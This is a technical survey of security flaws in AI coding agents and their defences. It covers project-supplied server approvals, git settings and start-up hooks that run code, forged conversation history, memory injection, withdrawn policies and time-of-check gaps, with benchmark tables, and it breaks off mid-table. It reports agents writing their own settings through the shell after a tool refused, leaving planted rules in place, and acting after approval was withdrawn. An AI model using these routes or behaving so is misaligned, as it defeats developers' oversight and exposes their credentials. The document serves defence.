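The security company Adversa AI gave the name TrustFall to a flaw in which a project supplies both a server and the approval for it. A downloaded repository contains a list of servers and a settings file that marks them as approved. When the developer trusts the folder, the harness starts the servers without requesting further approval. They run outside any sandbox, with all of the developer's rights, before the model has read anything.

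Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) found that four command-line agents start a project's servers once the user trusts the folder. Gemini CLI's trust prompt lists the servers by name, Cursor CLI's warns about servers in general, and those of Claude Code and Copilot CLI don't mention servers. All four preselect the answer that trusts the folder. Earlier versions of Claude Code warned that the server list could run code and let the user trust the folder with its servers switched off, but version 2.1 removed the warning and the option.

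Claude Code refuses several risky settings if they come from a project file, including one that switches on automatic approval of built-in tools. If a project's settings would bypass permissions altogether, Claude Code shows a red warning with the exit option preselected. But version 2.1.129, which Adversa AI tested, still accepted three settings from project files: approval of all the project's servers, approval of named servers, and rules that allow particular tool calls. Since October 2025, Anthropic had fixed three other flaws that began with settings in a project file, but each fix covered only the setting involved.

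Anthropic declined to change the remaining three. It again maintains that trusting a folder means consenting to the folder's full configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users can't tell from the prompt what they are agreeing to. According to the prompt, Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but a server that Claude Code starts can also read the user's keys and other projects.

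Blocking these settings in the shared project file would not be enough, because Claude Code also reads a second settings file in the project folder. This file is meant for one user's choices and overrides the shared one. In the versions Belt examined, the harness also stored the user's approvals there. A repository can include a file with the same name, and the harness then cannot distinguish the attacker's entries from the user's. To do so, it would have to store approvals outside the project and ignore any that the project supplies.

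Automated runs have no approval prompt. Many projects automatically build and test every proposed change, and some let an agent review the change in the same environment. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* reports that Anthropic's component for such runs on GitHub turned on approval of all project servers and then worked on the contributor's branch. An outsider could therefore include a server in a proposed change, and it would run once a user with sufficient rights started the review. An integrity check on the approval setting would not have caught this, because Anthropic's software had set it. The approval was too broad for a folder that a stranger controls.

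### Files outside the protected list

Every case so far involved a file that the vendor knew to be sensitive. In September 2026, Manifold Security published eight ways to run code in seven coding agents through git's configuration. According to the website grith, Claude Code and Codex were among the affected agents, and four of the eight flaws had no fix at publication. One of git's settings holds a command that git runs during routine operations, such as listing changed files. Coding agents call git at start-up to learn about the project, so if an attacker has put a command in a repository's copy of this setting, git runs it. heise's *AI agents automatically execute git malicious code at startup* adds that the command runs outside the sandbox and before any trust prompt.

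An ordinary download with git doesn't copy this configuration file, so the attacker has to deliver the whole folder another way, such as in an archive. A widely cited protection that git's developers added in 2022 doesn't cover this route. When grith tested a harmful setting on git 2.43.0, it worked both in the standard configuration and with the 2022 protection. It failed only when the program calling git emptied the setting each time it started git, as Claude Code does.

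Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a software-monitoring company, found two more ways for a project to start a program once the user has trusted its folder. OpenAI had made Codex ask for approval before running a project's hooks, but the project's server settings could also start a program and didn't need that approval. In Claude Code, a project could change the list of folders where the system looks for programs, so that the agent's automatic calls to git started a program from the repository instead.

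If a vendor added git's configuration to the files its harness hashes, the harness would raise false alarms, because git rewrites that file in normal use, for instance when a developer starts tracking a new branch. Claude Code instead removes the setting's effect, which avoids the false alarms. Neither measure covers similar settings that other programs the agent calls may have. A harness can protect more broadly by starting no outside program until the user has trusted the folder, and then running such programs inside the sandbox.

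### A start-up hook added by malicious code

Attackers who can already run code on the laptop can use agent settings to keep that access. In May 2026, a campaign on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, added start-up hooks to agents' settings. A package's installation script normally runs as a same-account process. If the script adds a hook to the user settings in the example, the harness runs the attacker's code at the start of every session, even after the developer has removed the package.

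*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists hooks and configuration among the places where an attacker can leave a lasting implant. It reports that package worms and persistence in agent state have occurred outside laboratories. It also explains that cleanup is difficult because replacing one infected part, such as the model or a message, leaves implants in the others. The developer would have to restore every kind of stored state that the package could reach.

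A hash stored under the same account wouldn't stop this attacker. Securing the agent's settings also protects only one of many places where the script could hide, because it could add itself to the files that the developer's command line runs at start-up. Comparing the settings from another machine is still worthwhile, because a hook that nobody on the team added is strong evidence of a break-in and could lead the developer to the other changes.

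### Making settings read-only

Write protection prevents changes instead of detecting them afterwards, but it works only if it covers every way of writing to the file. Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in bypass mode, but a shell command could still write there. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The agent was trying to finish its task and was not under attack.

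An operating system sandbox can block this route by making the settings files read-only for the agent and every command it starts. The sandbox also has to stop them from creating new settings files, or the agent can repeat the Cursor attack. The sandbox doesn't restrict the developer, who runs git in a separate window and may download a harmful server list with the next update.

Marking the files as read-only under the developer's own account is much weaker. Any program running under that account can remove the mark. On Linux and macOS, such a program can usually also delete a read-only file and create a new one with the same name, because deletion depends on the folder's permissions.

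### Settings managed by an administrator

Adversa AI recommends using managed settings, which only an administrator can change, to turn off blanket approval of project servers and limit named approvals to a fixed list. A developer who has the administrator password can do this on their own laptop, without an employer's IT department. The protection then applies to every repository they download.

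This protection has two possible weaknesses. Permission rules from other files still apply unless the administrator also turns on the setting that excludes them. A list of approved server names also has the weakness Belt described, because a project can put a different command under an approved name. An empty list avoids this by turning off all servers that projects define. According to Anthropic, users can instead define a server in their home folder, where project updates don't change it.

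Managed settings seem to be uncommon. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa AI's chief technology officer says the options are hard to understand and his company has rarely seen them configured securely, though that is one vendor's impression. Managed settings suit permission rules, hooks and a small set of approved servers, but they are less practical for a maintainer whose projects each need different tools.

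### Approvals bound to content

A harness can leave the server list in the project and tie the approval to its content. Belt, Mindgard and Immersive Labs all propose this, with small differences. The procedure is the same as for tool definitions, but the hash covers each server's name, command, arguments, environment variables, network address and connection type. The harness also hashes the other files that can start a program or loosen a rule, and any scripts they refer to. If a file has changed by the next start, the harness starts nothing from it until the user has seen the old and new versions and who made the change, and has approved the file again.

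According to Mindgard, Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but doesn't use it to cancel an old approval. Plugin4Shell showed for plug-ins that a stored hash gives no protection unless the harness compares it.

The harness has to store the hashes outside the project. If they are in the home folder, someone with write access only to the project can't change them directly, but the sandbox has to keep the agent from writing to that folder. Immersive Labs concedes that an attacker with local access could change the hashes, and that some users will approve every prompt without reading it. The prompt also has to describe the command accurately.

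The hash covers a command's text but may not cover the program it runs. Many server lists contain a command that downloads a package from a public registry and runs it. If the package's author releases a harmful version, the command stays the same and its hash still matches. The definition therefore has to name an exact version of the package, and the harness or the package manager has to compare the downloaded files with a hash of that version.

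A harness that reloads its settings during a session has to repeat the check at each reload. In the Copilot attack, the agent changed the setting and used it within the same session, so a check made only at start-up would not have detected the change in time.

### Detecting a change afterwards

A program on another machine could hash the settings once a day and report differences, as Tripwire did for system files. A daily check would be too late for most of these attacks, because a start-up hook or a malicious server needs only a few seconds to copy the developer's keys. Adversa AI warns that the agent's own logs may contain no trace of the attack, because the code runs before the first visible prompt. It advises replacing every credential that a past run on an untrusted repository could have accessed.

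A project can also block changes to its server list until a person has reviewed them. This protects everyone who downloads the project after the review, but not Breen's maintainer, because the attack happens when the maintainer opens the branch to review it.

### What would have protected the example agent?

Suppose someone tries each of these attacks on the developer's laptop, and that the project folder also contains a list of tool servers. The table compares four defences, each used alone:

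- A sandbox makes existing settings files read-only for the agent and its commands.
- Managed settings contain all permission rules and hooks, and switch off servers that a project defines.
- The harness binds approvals to hashes in the home folder, checks them at every load and ignores approvals from the project.
- Another machine compares the settings with approved copies once a day.

| Attack | Read-only for the agent | Managed settings | Approval bound to a hash | Daily comparison |
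|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bug report leads the agent to loosen its approval rule | Stops it | Stop it | Stops it | Reports it, perhaps after a command has run |
| The agent creates a settings file that did not exist | Stops it only if the sandbox also blocks new files | Stop it | Stops it if the harness recorded that the file was absent | Reports it late |
| A project update puts a new command under an approved server's name | No effect, because the developer's own update writes the file | Stop it | Stops it | Reports it late |
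| Another user of the laptop plants machine-wide settings | No effect | Stop it only if ordinary users can't write to the folder | Stops it only if the harness also checks machine-wide files | Reports it late, if it covers that folder |
| A downloaded project approves its own server | No effect | Stop it | Stops it, because the harness asks the user about the server | No approved copy to compare with |
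| A git setting in a downloaded folder starts a program | No effect | No effect | Stops it only if the harness checks git's settings before calling git | No approved copy to compare with |
| A malicious package adds a start-up hook | No effect if the developer installs the package outside the sandbox | Stop the hook, but not the package's first run | No effect if the package also replaces the stored hash | Reports it |

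Managed settings stop the most attacks in the table. They suit the example well because the project needs only one server, which the developer can define in the home folder. Approvals bound to a hash would be more useful to someone who reviews strangers' branches and needs different servers for each project. With either option, stopping the git attack requires changing how the agent calls git.

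## Can checks protect conversation history and memory?

The maintainers approve each version of the settings file, but conversation history and memory change too often for a person to do the same. The agent is also authorised to write to them. If the harness compared today's memory file with yesterday's copy, it would find a difference almost every day, usually because the agent had saved a useful note.

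Conversation history and memory have no fixed copy to compare with, so a check has to test each change as it happens. It can establish that an entry came in through the harness and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry is true or that the agent would have written it without the influence of planted text.

### Rewriting earlier turns

In a common arrangement, the harness sends the provider the whole conversation with each model call, including the model's earlier replies and tool results, and the provider keeps no copy to check it against. Anyone who controls the client, or the file from which it loads an old session, can therefore change what the model seems to have written or what a tool seems to have returned.

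In the example, the history is a plain text file in the home folder. Suppose the agent asks to delete an old database table and the developer refuses. Later, a process running under the same account edits the file to change the refusal to consent. When the developer resumes the session, the model receives a history in which the developer agreed. The harness still applies its own rules to the deletion, but the history no longer gives the model a reason to avoid it.

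Users can also forge the conversation history. Someone who wants help that a model normally refuses can insert a fake earlier reply in which the model agrees. Here the provider is the one who needs the check, and it can't rely on a hash stored on the user's laptop.

### History on the server and signed replies

A provider can prevent the client from rewriting earlier turns by keeping the history on its own server and accepting only new messages. But tools such as the example agent's test command run on the laptop, so the server has to accept whatever results the client reports. A process running under the same account can alter a result before the harness sends it, and the server will store the altered version.

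Alternatively, the provider can sign what the model writes and verify the signature when the client sends the text back. Some providers already do this for the reasoning a model produces before a tool call. If the signature covers only the text, an attacker can copy a genuine "yes, go ahead" from one conversation into another. To prevent this, the provider must also sign the conversation's identifier and everything that came before the reply. A signature on the model's words alone also leaves the user's messages and tool results unprotected, so it wouldn't reveal the change from refusal to consent.

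### A chain with an edited entry and a false one

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose a hash chain that covers tool results too. They call it authenticated context. Every conversation belongs to one named user or agent, and nobody else may add to it. For each tool call, the agent signs the request, the tool signs its result, and the system computes a new hash:

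Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ signature on the request ‖ result)

Each request has to carry the current value of a counter that goes up by one each time, so an attacker can't reuse an old signed request.

A simplified chain of four entries shows what this detects. A service under a separate account stores the last hash, h₄. After the session, an attacker edits the bug report in entry 2 to add a claim that the maintainers want the password check removed.

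| Entry | What it records | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's request to fix a login bug | h₁ | h₁ |
| 2 | The bug report from the ticket server | h₂ | h₂′ |
| 3 | The agent's change to the login code | h₃ | h₃′ |
| 4 | The result of the tests | h₄ | h₄′ |

The edit also changes the hashes of entries 3 and 4. The harness recomputes the chain, gets h₄′ instead of the stored h₄ and detects the edit. Comparing only h₄ shows that something changed, but not which entry. To find the entry, the harness also needs trusted copies of the earlier hashes.

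Now suppose the false claim is already in the bug report when the agent first requests it. The agent's request and the server's signature on the result are both genuine. The harness computes h₂ from the report with the false claim in it, so every later check succeeds. Any outsider who can file a bug report can plant such a claim.

Rajagopalan and Rao give the example of an inserted line stating that the user is an administrator. If someone writes the line directly into the history, the chain exposes it because no signed request accounts for it. If the line came from a document the agent opened, the chain includes it like any other text and does not expose it.

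Rajagopalan and Rao propose authenticated prompts for that case. When an agent turns a request into smaller instructions, each instruction carries a signature, a link to the instruction it came from, the user's original request and a policy. The new policy allows only what the previous instruction, the tool and the organisation all allow, and forbids whatever any of them forbids. They prove that permissions therefore can't grow from one instruction to the next. If the developer's request rules out reading credentials, no instruction that the agent derives from it can restore that permission, whatever the bug report contains.

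The agent's own key signs the derived instructions, so a valid signature doesn't show that the developer wanted them. An optional component scores how far an instruction has moved from the original request, but it relies on a model's judgement. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their design doesn't verify intent or prevent the misuse of permissions an agent legitimately has. They report that it detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms and added 1.8% overhead. They left the details of the evaluation for a later version, so the proofs are better evidence than the detection rate.

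### Attacks on the memory of OpenClaw and its variants

A false entry in a conversation can affect the rest of that conversation. In memory it can affect every later one. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested this on OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on the user's machine, and on two variants with added protection, NemoClaw and SeClaw. They ran the real software in containers, with marked fake credentials whose appearance in the wrong place would reveal a leak. Of their 406 tasks, 60 concern stored state:

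- **Memory injection (20 tasks).** The user asks the agent to process an email or document that contains short directives, for example to show output without hiding secrets. The agent saves a summary to memory. After a restart, the user asks for an ordinary configuration review.
- **Direct edits (10 tasks).** A skill adds a section of "preferences" to the memory file without going through the model.
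- **Saved credentials (20 tasks).** The user asks the agent to debug a connection and save its main findings, and the agent saves the passwords too.
- **Configuration tampering (10 tasks).** A skill edits the agent's configuration, for instance so that commands run without approval.

The table shows how often the attacks on stored state succeeded, over all four groups.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
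|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |

SeClaw audits the agent's memory and can restore an earlier snapshot of it. On the three groups of memory tasks, this lowered the attack success rate by only about one percentage point on average. Over all 60 tasks, SeClaw's average was ten points better than OpenClaw's, or about six tasks. Six of the ten configuration attacks were impossible on SeClaw because it doesn't have the settings they target. Almost all of the improvement on stored state therefore seems to come from having fewer settings to attack.

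Niu and colleagues list hashing or version control of memory files as a defence against all three groups of memory tasks. This defence is doubtful for the injection and saved-credentials tasks, because the agent writes the bad entry itself. Only the direct edits would cause a mismatch.

The differences between models are larger than most of those between platforms. On OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded in 46 of the 60 tasks with GPT-5.4 and in 6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Users can't rely on this difference, because SeClaw's changes improved results for GPT-5.4 but worsened them for Claude Opus 4.6, and the companies have since released newer models.

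### Planted rules that an agent notices but leaves in place

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once a harmful rule is already in an agent's files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, planted one rule at a time and gave the agent an everyday task. One rule told the agent to include code in every new Python file to read and print the user's private login key. Another told it to install an old software package with known security flaws. The third told it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. The table shows how often the agent carried out the rule in a single session, with ten trials per figure.

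| Agent and model | Print the private key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each rule was in a different file, so the columns don't show which goal is the most dangerous. Results from ten trials can also vary a lot by chance. In another series with the same set-up, Haiku 4.5 followed the key rule in 60% of first sessions instead of 80%.

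In that other series, the agent worked through three sessions in the same workspace. Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten runs. It recognised the credit card rule as a probable injection and offered to delete it, but left it in place in nine of ten runs. GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 deleted the card rule more often, in about half of their runs. A weaker model that later opens the same workspace could follow a rule that was left in place.

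Haiku 4.5 printed the key in 60% of runs in the first session and 100% in the last. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the harmful code was added to a project file in the first session, and the agent then treated that file as an example to copy. After that, restoring the memory file would not have removed the attack.

Whether an integrity check would help depends on how the rule got into the file. Gadgil and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration by Cisco, in which a malicious package changed Claude Code's memory files directly. Comparing the files against a hash stored where the package couldn't change it would detect this. Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.50. But many users copy instruction files from public repositories. If a user pastes in a file that contains a harmful rule and approves it, the hash will match in every later session.

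In their early trials, Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make an agent write outside text into these files, whereas Niu and colleagues often succeeded. The two teams used different agents, models and texts, so neither result gives a general success rate. Both suggest separating rules from notes. Standing instructions rarely change, so the harness can compare their hashes at every start, as with settings, and require a person to approve each new version. The agent can keep its notes in another file, which the harness treats as information, not as rules.

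### How a summary loses the source of a claim

Summarizing an agent's history can remove the details that kept a careful note harmless. Suppose the history says that a bug report from an unknown person claims the maintainers have dropped the code review requirement, and that nobody has confirmed this. When the history gets too long, the harness uses a model to shorten it. The summary may read "The maintainers have dropped the code review requirement," which makes the unconfirmed claim look like an established fact.

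A hash can't detect this loss, because the summariser is an authorised writer. Comparing the summary with the original history wouldn't help either, because a summary is supposed to differ from the original.

In a similar case from the *Bad Memory* tests, GPT-5.2 didn't install the flawed package, but it also didn't identify the rule as harmful. It moved the rule from a file of preferences to the main instruction file, which the harness loads in every session, and reworded it as a fact about which version the project's tests expect. The reworded rule had more authority than the original and no record of its source.

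A harness can prevent this loss by storing provenance separately from the text, in a field that the model can't edit. When a model combines several entries, the harness gives the result the lowest level of trust among them. This rule is strict, since one sentence from a stranger makes a summary of fifty entries untrusted. The harness can reduce the problem by summarising the user's own statements separately from everything else.

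### PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) bases a complete memory system on provenance. The system trusts only what the user typed and exact values that the user, or a model acting as verifier, has confirmed. It treats everything from web pages, tools and files as untrusted, including any summary of it. The main model can't read untrusted entries and receives only a handle, which refers to the text without revealing it. A second model can read the untrusted entries but can't use any tools.

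Suppose the developer asks the agent to email a status update to the person who reported a bug last week:

1. The main model asks the memory for the reporter's address.
2. The second model finds the address in the stored bug report, and the harness returns a handle.
3. The main model calls the email tool with the handle as the recipient.
4. The harness pauses and shows the exact address, its source and the developer's original request.
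5. If the developer confirms, the email tool receives exactly that address.

Jiang and colleagues proved two guarantees for this design and checked the proofs for the single-user case with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The first guarantee, action integrity, covers tools that can do harm, such as email. Every value that reaches such a tool is exactly what the user either typed or confirmed for that tool.

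Reasoning integrity concerns the main model's behaviour. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting point, the same user input and the same random choices, but with different untrusted entries in memory. Let DT be everything the confirmation step displays, together with the decisions taken there, and let Beh be everything the main model does. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Planted text can therefore change the agent's behaviour only if it also changes something on the confirmation screen.

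PerMIT still needs the ordinary checks because its proofs assume that every label gives the true source, that nobody can change stored entries and that the screen shows the real content. If a process running under the same account can relabel a bug report as text the developer typed, both guarantees fail, so the labels need a protected hash or a separate account.

A confirmation may also cover more than the user expects, because it applies to one value and one tool but is not limited to a particular task or time. If the developer confirms the reporter's address for a status update, the agent can later send a different document to the same address without asking. A confirmed value may still be wrong, because trust here means only that someone authorised it.

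The tests used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a single tool result plants an instruction that becomes active in a later session. The table compares PerMIT with an undefended memory system that adds matching entries to the model's input. Usefulness is the average score out of 100 across seven abilities.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, PerMIT confirming everything | Usefulness, undefended | Usefulness, PerMIT with perfect decisions | Usefulness, PerMIT with the model deciding |
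|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 82 | 96 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 10% | 67 | 91 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 10% | 54 | 90 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 99 | 86 | 79 |

When the model itself or a small separate model decided what to confirm, no attack succeeded with any of the four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this is little evidence that the defence works, because no attack succeeded without a defence either. With Kimi K2.5, PerMIT prevented most attacks even when it confirmed every request, so hiding the text from the main model helps a good deal on its own.

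GPT-5.4 lost 20 points of usefulness when it made the decisions itself. The other three models gained, but PerMIT also searches memory differently, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change came from the confirmations. A weak verifier can also reduce usefulness, which fell to 50 when one of the small models decided for Kimi K2.5. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who search for wording that deceives the verifier, which is how others defeated DataSentinel.

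They also haven't measured how much work the confirmations create for people. In a simulation of 120 users who share 122 entries, each user had to confirm about six values when working alone. When users share confirmations, an entry that enough of them have confirmed becomes available to everyone without further questions. This saved each user 2.36 confirmations, or 38%.

Sharing memory between users gives an attacker a new target. Suppose an entry needs N confirmations, the attacker controls f of the users, and each honest user spots a harmful entry with probability q. The probability that a harmful entry passes without a rejection is then at most (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᶠ. With N = 10, f = 3 and q = 0.6, this bound is 0.4⁷, or about 0.16%. If an honest user rejects the entry, a panel of later users decides, and the chance that the panel wrongly clears it adds to the risk. For their own example settings,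 Jiang and colleagues calculate a total risk of at most 0.9% per attempt.

The low risks depend on users making different mistakes. If all seven honest users relied on the same model, they would all miss any entry it missed, and the risk would be close to 40%. Jiang and colleagues find in simulations that shared errors raise the risk, and they recommend a mix of models and users. But in their live tests with communities of up to 90 agents, each community used a single family of models. None of the 12 harmful entries they submitted gained general approval, but 12 entries are too few to confirm an approval rate below 1%.

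### Entries that someone has withdrawn

An entry can be genuine and correctly labelled but out of date. Suppose the example agent's memory contains the maintainers' April rule that commands need no approval and their May rule that restored the requirement. Both came from the maintainers, so a provenance check accepts both. The memory needs a freshness check, like the version counter for the settings file.

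Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as withdrawn but keep it so users can look up what was true earlier. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five such systems act on the mark: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. The researchers stored an old policy permitting a harmful action and a new one forbidding it. An agent then queried the memory with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one scenario, the old policy required only one reviewer before new software went live. The study covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination.

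When Shen and colleagues marked the old policies as withdrawn themselves, cognee and langmem kept none of them, and mem0 withheld them by default. Graphiti returned them in every scenario, and so did mem0 after the researchers changed one setting. Both ranked the old policies above their replacements, probably because the old ones used more absolute wording. The text that reached the model didn't include the withdrawal mark, so the model saw two contradictory rules and couldn't tell which one applied. The table shows how often the agents chose the unsafe action.

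| Defence | Graphiti | mem0 with the changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 42.1% |
| Instruction to ignore outdated facts | 38.4% | 36.0% |
| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 19.0% | 17.2% |
| Memory returns only entries without the mark | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus the instruction | 0% | 0% |
| Separate guard between agent and memory | 0% | 0% |

The instruction helped little because it didn't identify the outdated facts that the model was supposed to ignore. The filter on actions worked better, but the researchers had given it the text of the withdrawn policies, which a real system might not have. The only defences that worked completely were those that removed the entry before the model read it.

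Using a more capable model didn't solve the problem. Without a defence, GPT-5.5 chose the unsafe action in a third of its trials, and rates across models ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents chose the unsafe action in 81% of trials when their instructions had no rule against it and in 12.9% when their instructions had one. The two groups used different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the rule alone.

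In practice, withdrawn entries may never be marked. Shen and colleagues also gave the systems ordinary text stating that a new policy replaced the old one, and left each system to detect the change. Graphiti recorded the withdrawal in four of nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. Zep also doesn't expose the mark to applications that use it, so they can't filter out withdrawn entries.

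The guard in the last row of the table is meant to cover these cases. It sits between the agent and the memory and withholds marked entries, then withholds the older entry in each contradictory pair it finds. With mem0 and unmarked entries, it eliminated the few remaining unsafe actions. With Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810, because Zep splits a policy into several pieces and marks only some of them. The guard also withheld entries that were still valid, including 6 of 24 in one mem0 configuration.

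An earlier version of the guard shows why entries need a reliable date or version number. When it couldn't determine which of two entries was older, it used the order of the search results. With one memory system, this made it withhold the current policy and keep the withdrawn one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both entries in such cases and reports the conflict.

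## Does a check still hold when the action is carried out?

A check applies only to the moment it is made, and the agent acts later. Security engineers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If the data changes during it, the agent acts on something that nobody has checked. For example, a guard that removes withdrawn entries from an agent's memory can't remove one that the maintainers withdraw ten seconds after the agent has read it.

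### Twenty seconds between check and use

Suppose the example project contains a script that updates a database. The rules let the agent run the script without approval if its hash matches the one the maintainers recorded when they reviewed it. The maintainers keep that hash on their own server, where no attacker can change it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The harness hashes the script, and the hash matches the reviewed version |
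| 1 second | The model receives the script and starts to plan the update |
| 13 seconds | In another window, the developer downloads the latest project files, including a contributor's unreviewed change to the script |
| 21 seconds | The model replies with a call to run the script |
| 22 seconds | The harness runs the changed script |

The hash and the reference value were both sound, but the harness didn't run the bytes it had checked.

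In older software, the gap between the check and the action often lasts less than a thousandth of a second, so an attacker may need many attempts to hit it. An agent's gap lasts at least as long as the model takes to reply, and waiting for a person's approval makes it longer. If the harness checks a script and then asks for approval while the developer is at lunch, the gap may last 40 minutes. That gives a process running under the developer's account plenty of time to notice the request and replace the script.

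Longer gaps also make accidents more likely. If colleagues change a file at random moments, an average of λ times per second, the chance of at least one change during a gap of t seconds is 1 − e^(−λt). For a file that changes ten times in an eight-hour day, the chance is 0.7% for a 20-second gap and 57% for a 40-minute gap.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and classed only two as studies of the gap between check and use. He argues that research on MCP threats deals with the same problem under other names. The rug pull fits this description, because the user's approval is the check and a tool call weeks later is the use. Rashidi also compares the gap to a flaw in Claude Code before version 1.0.111 that let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust prompt (CVE-2025-59536).

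### Three defences on 66 tasks

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how often ordinary agent tasks contain such a gap. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, office and chat services, and kept 66 after removing prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls. In 56 of the 66, a later call relied on information that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in the meantime. For example, an agent might read a calendar and then book a slot that someone else has just taken.

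They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewords the user's request so that the agent checks again immediately before acting, or checks and acts in one step. This reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53.
- **State monitoring.** GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and labels each pair of tools that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then follows the agent's calls, stops the second call of a labelled pair and alerts the user. It detected 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
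- **Tool fusing.** The harness combines a labelled pair into one tool, so that the model doesn't have to reply between the two calls. In the chat environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could be due to chance.

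The remaining cases persist mainly because the harness can only fuse pairs that the monitor has labelled, and the monitor misses most risky pairs. The monitor has information about what each tool does but not about what the user asked for, whereas Lilienthal and Hong considered both when they labelled the tasks by hand. Rewriting had little effect because most requests already specified the steps.

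A fused tool also leaves a small gap unless the service behind it reads and writes in a single operation. By the formula above, a colleague's change has only about a 0.002% chance of falling within a gap of 0.07 seconds. This protects well against accidents, but a program that watches for the first call can react within that time. The experiments counted opportunities for an attack but did not include an attacker who tried to use them.

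### A file that changes between reading and writing

The agent can also cause damage by writing back an outdated copy. Suppose it reads the file containing a project's login code, and a developer then adds a limit on password attempts. If the agent saves its edited copy of the whole file, the limit disappears. Doing the same with a settings file would in effect replay an old version, even with no attacker involved.

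Li and colleagues tested this by changing a file after an agent had read it but before the agent wrote to it. They used the same three coding agents whose access to their own settings they had examined. When a script issued the tool calls, only Claude Code's own file tool detected the change and blocked the write. The file tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the newer version. A shell command also overwrote it in all three agents.

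When a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose the actions, the colleague's edit survived in all 99 valid runs because the model reread the file or only added text at the end. This is reassuring for that model, but it doesn't rule out a loss rate of up to about 4%. The result also depends on the model behaving this way, which the harness doesn't enforce. Li and colleagues recommend a version check on every write that follows a read.

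### Approvals that must still hold at the moment of the effect

An approval can lapse while the file it concerns stays the same. If the maintainers approve a release and withdraw the approval while the agent is preparing it, the files still match their hashes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the service which makes a lasting change should verify the agent's authority in the same operation as the change. He calls this commit-time authorisation. If an agent wants to close ticket 42, the service has to confirm five conditions at that moment:

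1. The approval is still in force and names this exact change.
2. The facts it depended on still hold. For example, the ticket is still at the version for which the approver gave permission.
3. Any steps that had to finish first have finished.
4. The request matches the approved change in its target, operation and content.
5. The route is still open, so nobody has cancelled the part of the work that led to the request.

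One justification has to meet all the conditions that apply. Suppose a maintainer gives approval 3 for version 7 of the ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the maintainer gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still in force, and approval 4 names the current version. A service that looked for each fact separately would find both and close the ticket, although nobody currently approves closing version 8. If C is the set of available justifications and x is the current state together with the requested change, the rule is

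Permitted(x, C) ⟺ there is a J in C such that J meets every condition in x.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 repaired flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which the product did something that an approval did not cover. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the content of an approved script. In the other twelve, the product went beyond what the user had approved even though nothing had changed, for instance by running a command with arguments that the prompt had not shown. Thirteen of the 17 flaws concern OpenClaw, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are.

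He also tested whether models detect when their authority changes. Each of five models worked through 18 tasks. Their instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. In different runs, the agent received no signal, a notice that this had happened, or a tool for querying the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change, out of 36 runs unless another total is given. Claude Fable 5 has lower totals because its provider refused to answer some requests.

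| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
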